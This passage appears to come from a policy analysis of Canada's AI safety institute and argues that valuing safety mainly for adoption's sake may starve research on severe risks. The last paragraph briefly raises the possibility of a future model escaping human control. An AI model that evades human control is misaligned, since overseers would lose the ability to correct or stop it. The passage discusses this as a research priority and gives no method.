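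The government replies that safety and adoption support each other. Solomon told the Senate that "adoption moves at the speed of trust", and Schaan said the two main risks for Canada were a lack of trust and missing out on AI's benefits. The AI for All strategy cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems, and reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

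Businesses that want to use AI benefit from credible testing, so the two aims often coincide. They conflict when CAISI finds something alarming. If the institute found that a widely used model could leak customers' data, publishing the result would protect people but might slow adoption for a while. The institute would have to decide what to publish, and the department that runs it hopes to raise adoption fivefold.

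The trust argument also favours safety work that visibly reassures the public, such as a label for reliable products or a tool for detecting deepfakes. Research on whether a future model could escape human control may never affect anyone's decision to use a chatbot at work, even if that danger is greater. If the government values safety mainly because it encourages adoption, it has less reason to fund work on the severe risks that da Mota and Cass-Beggs wanted CAISI to put first.
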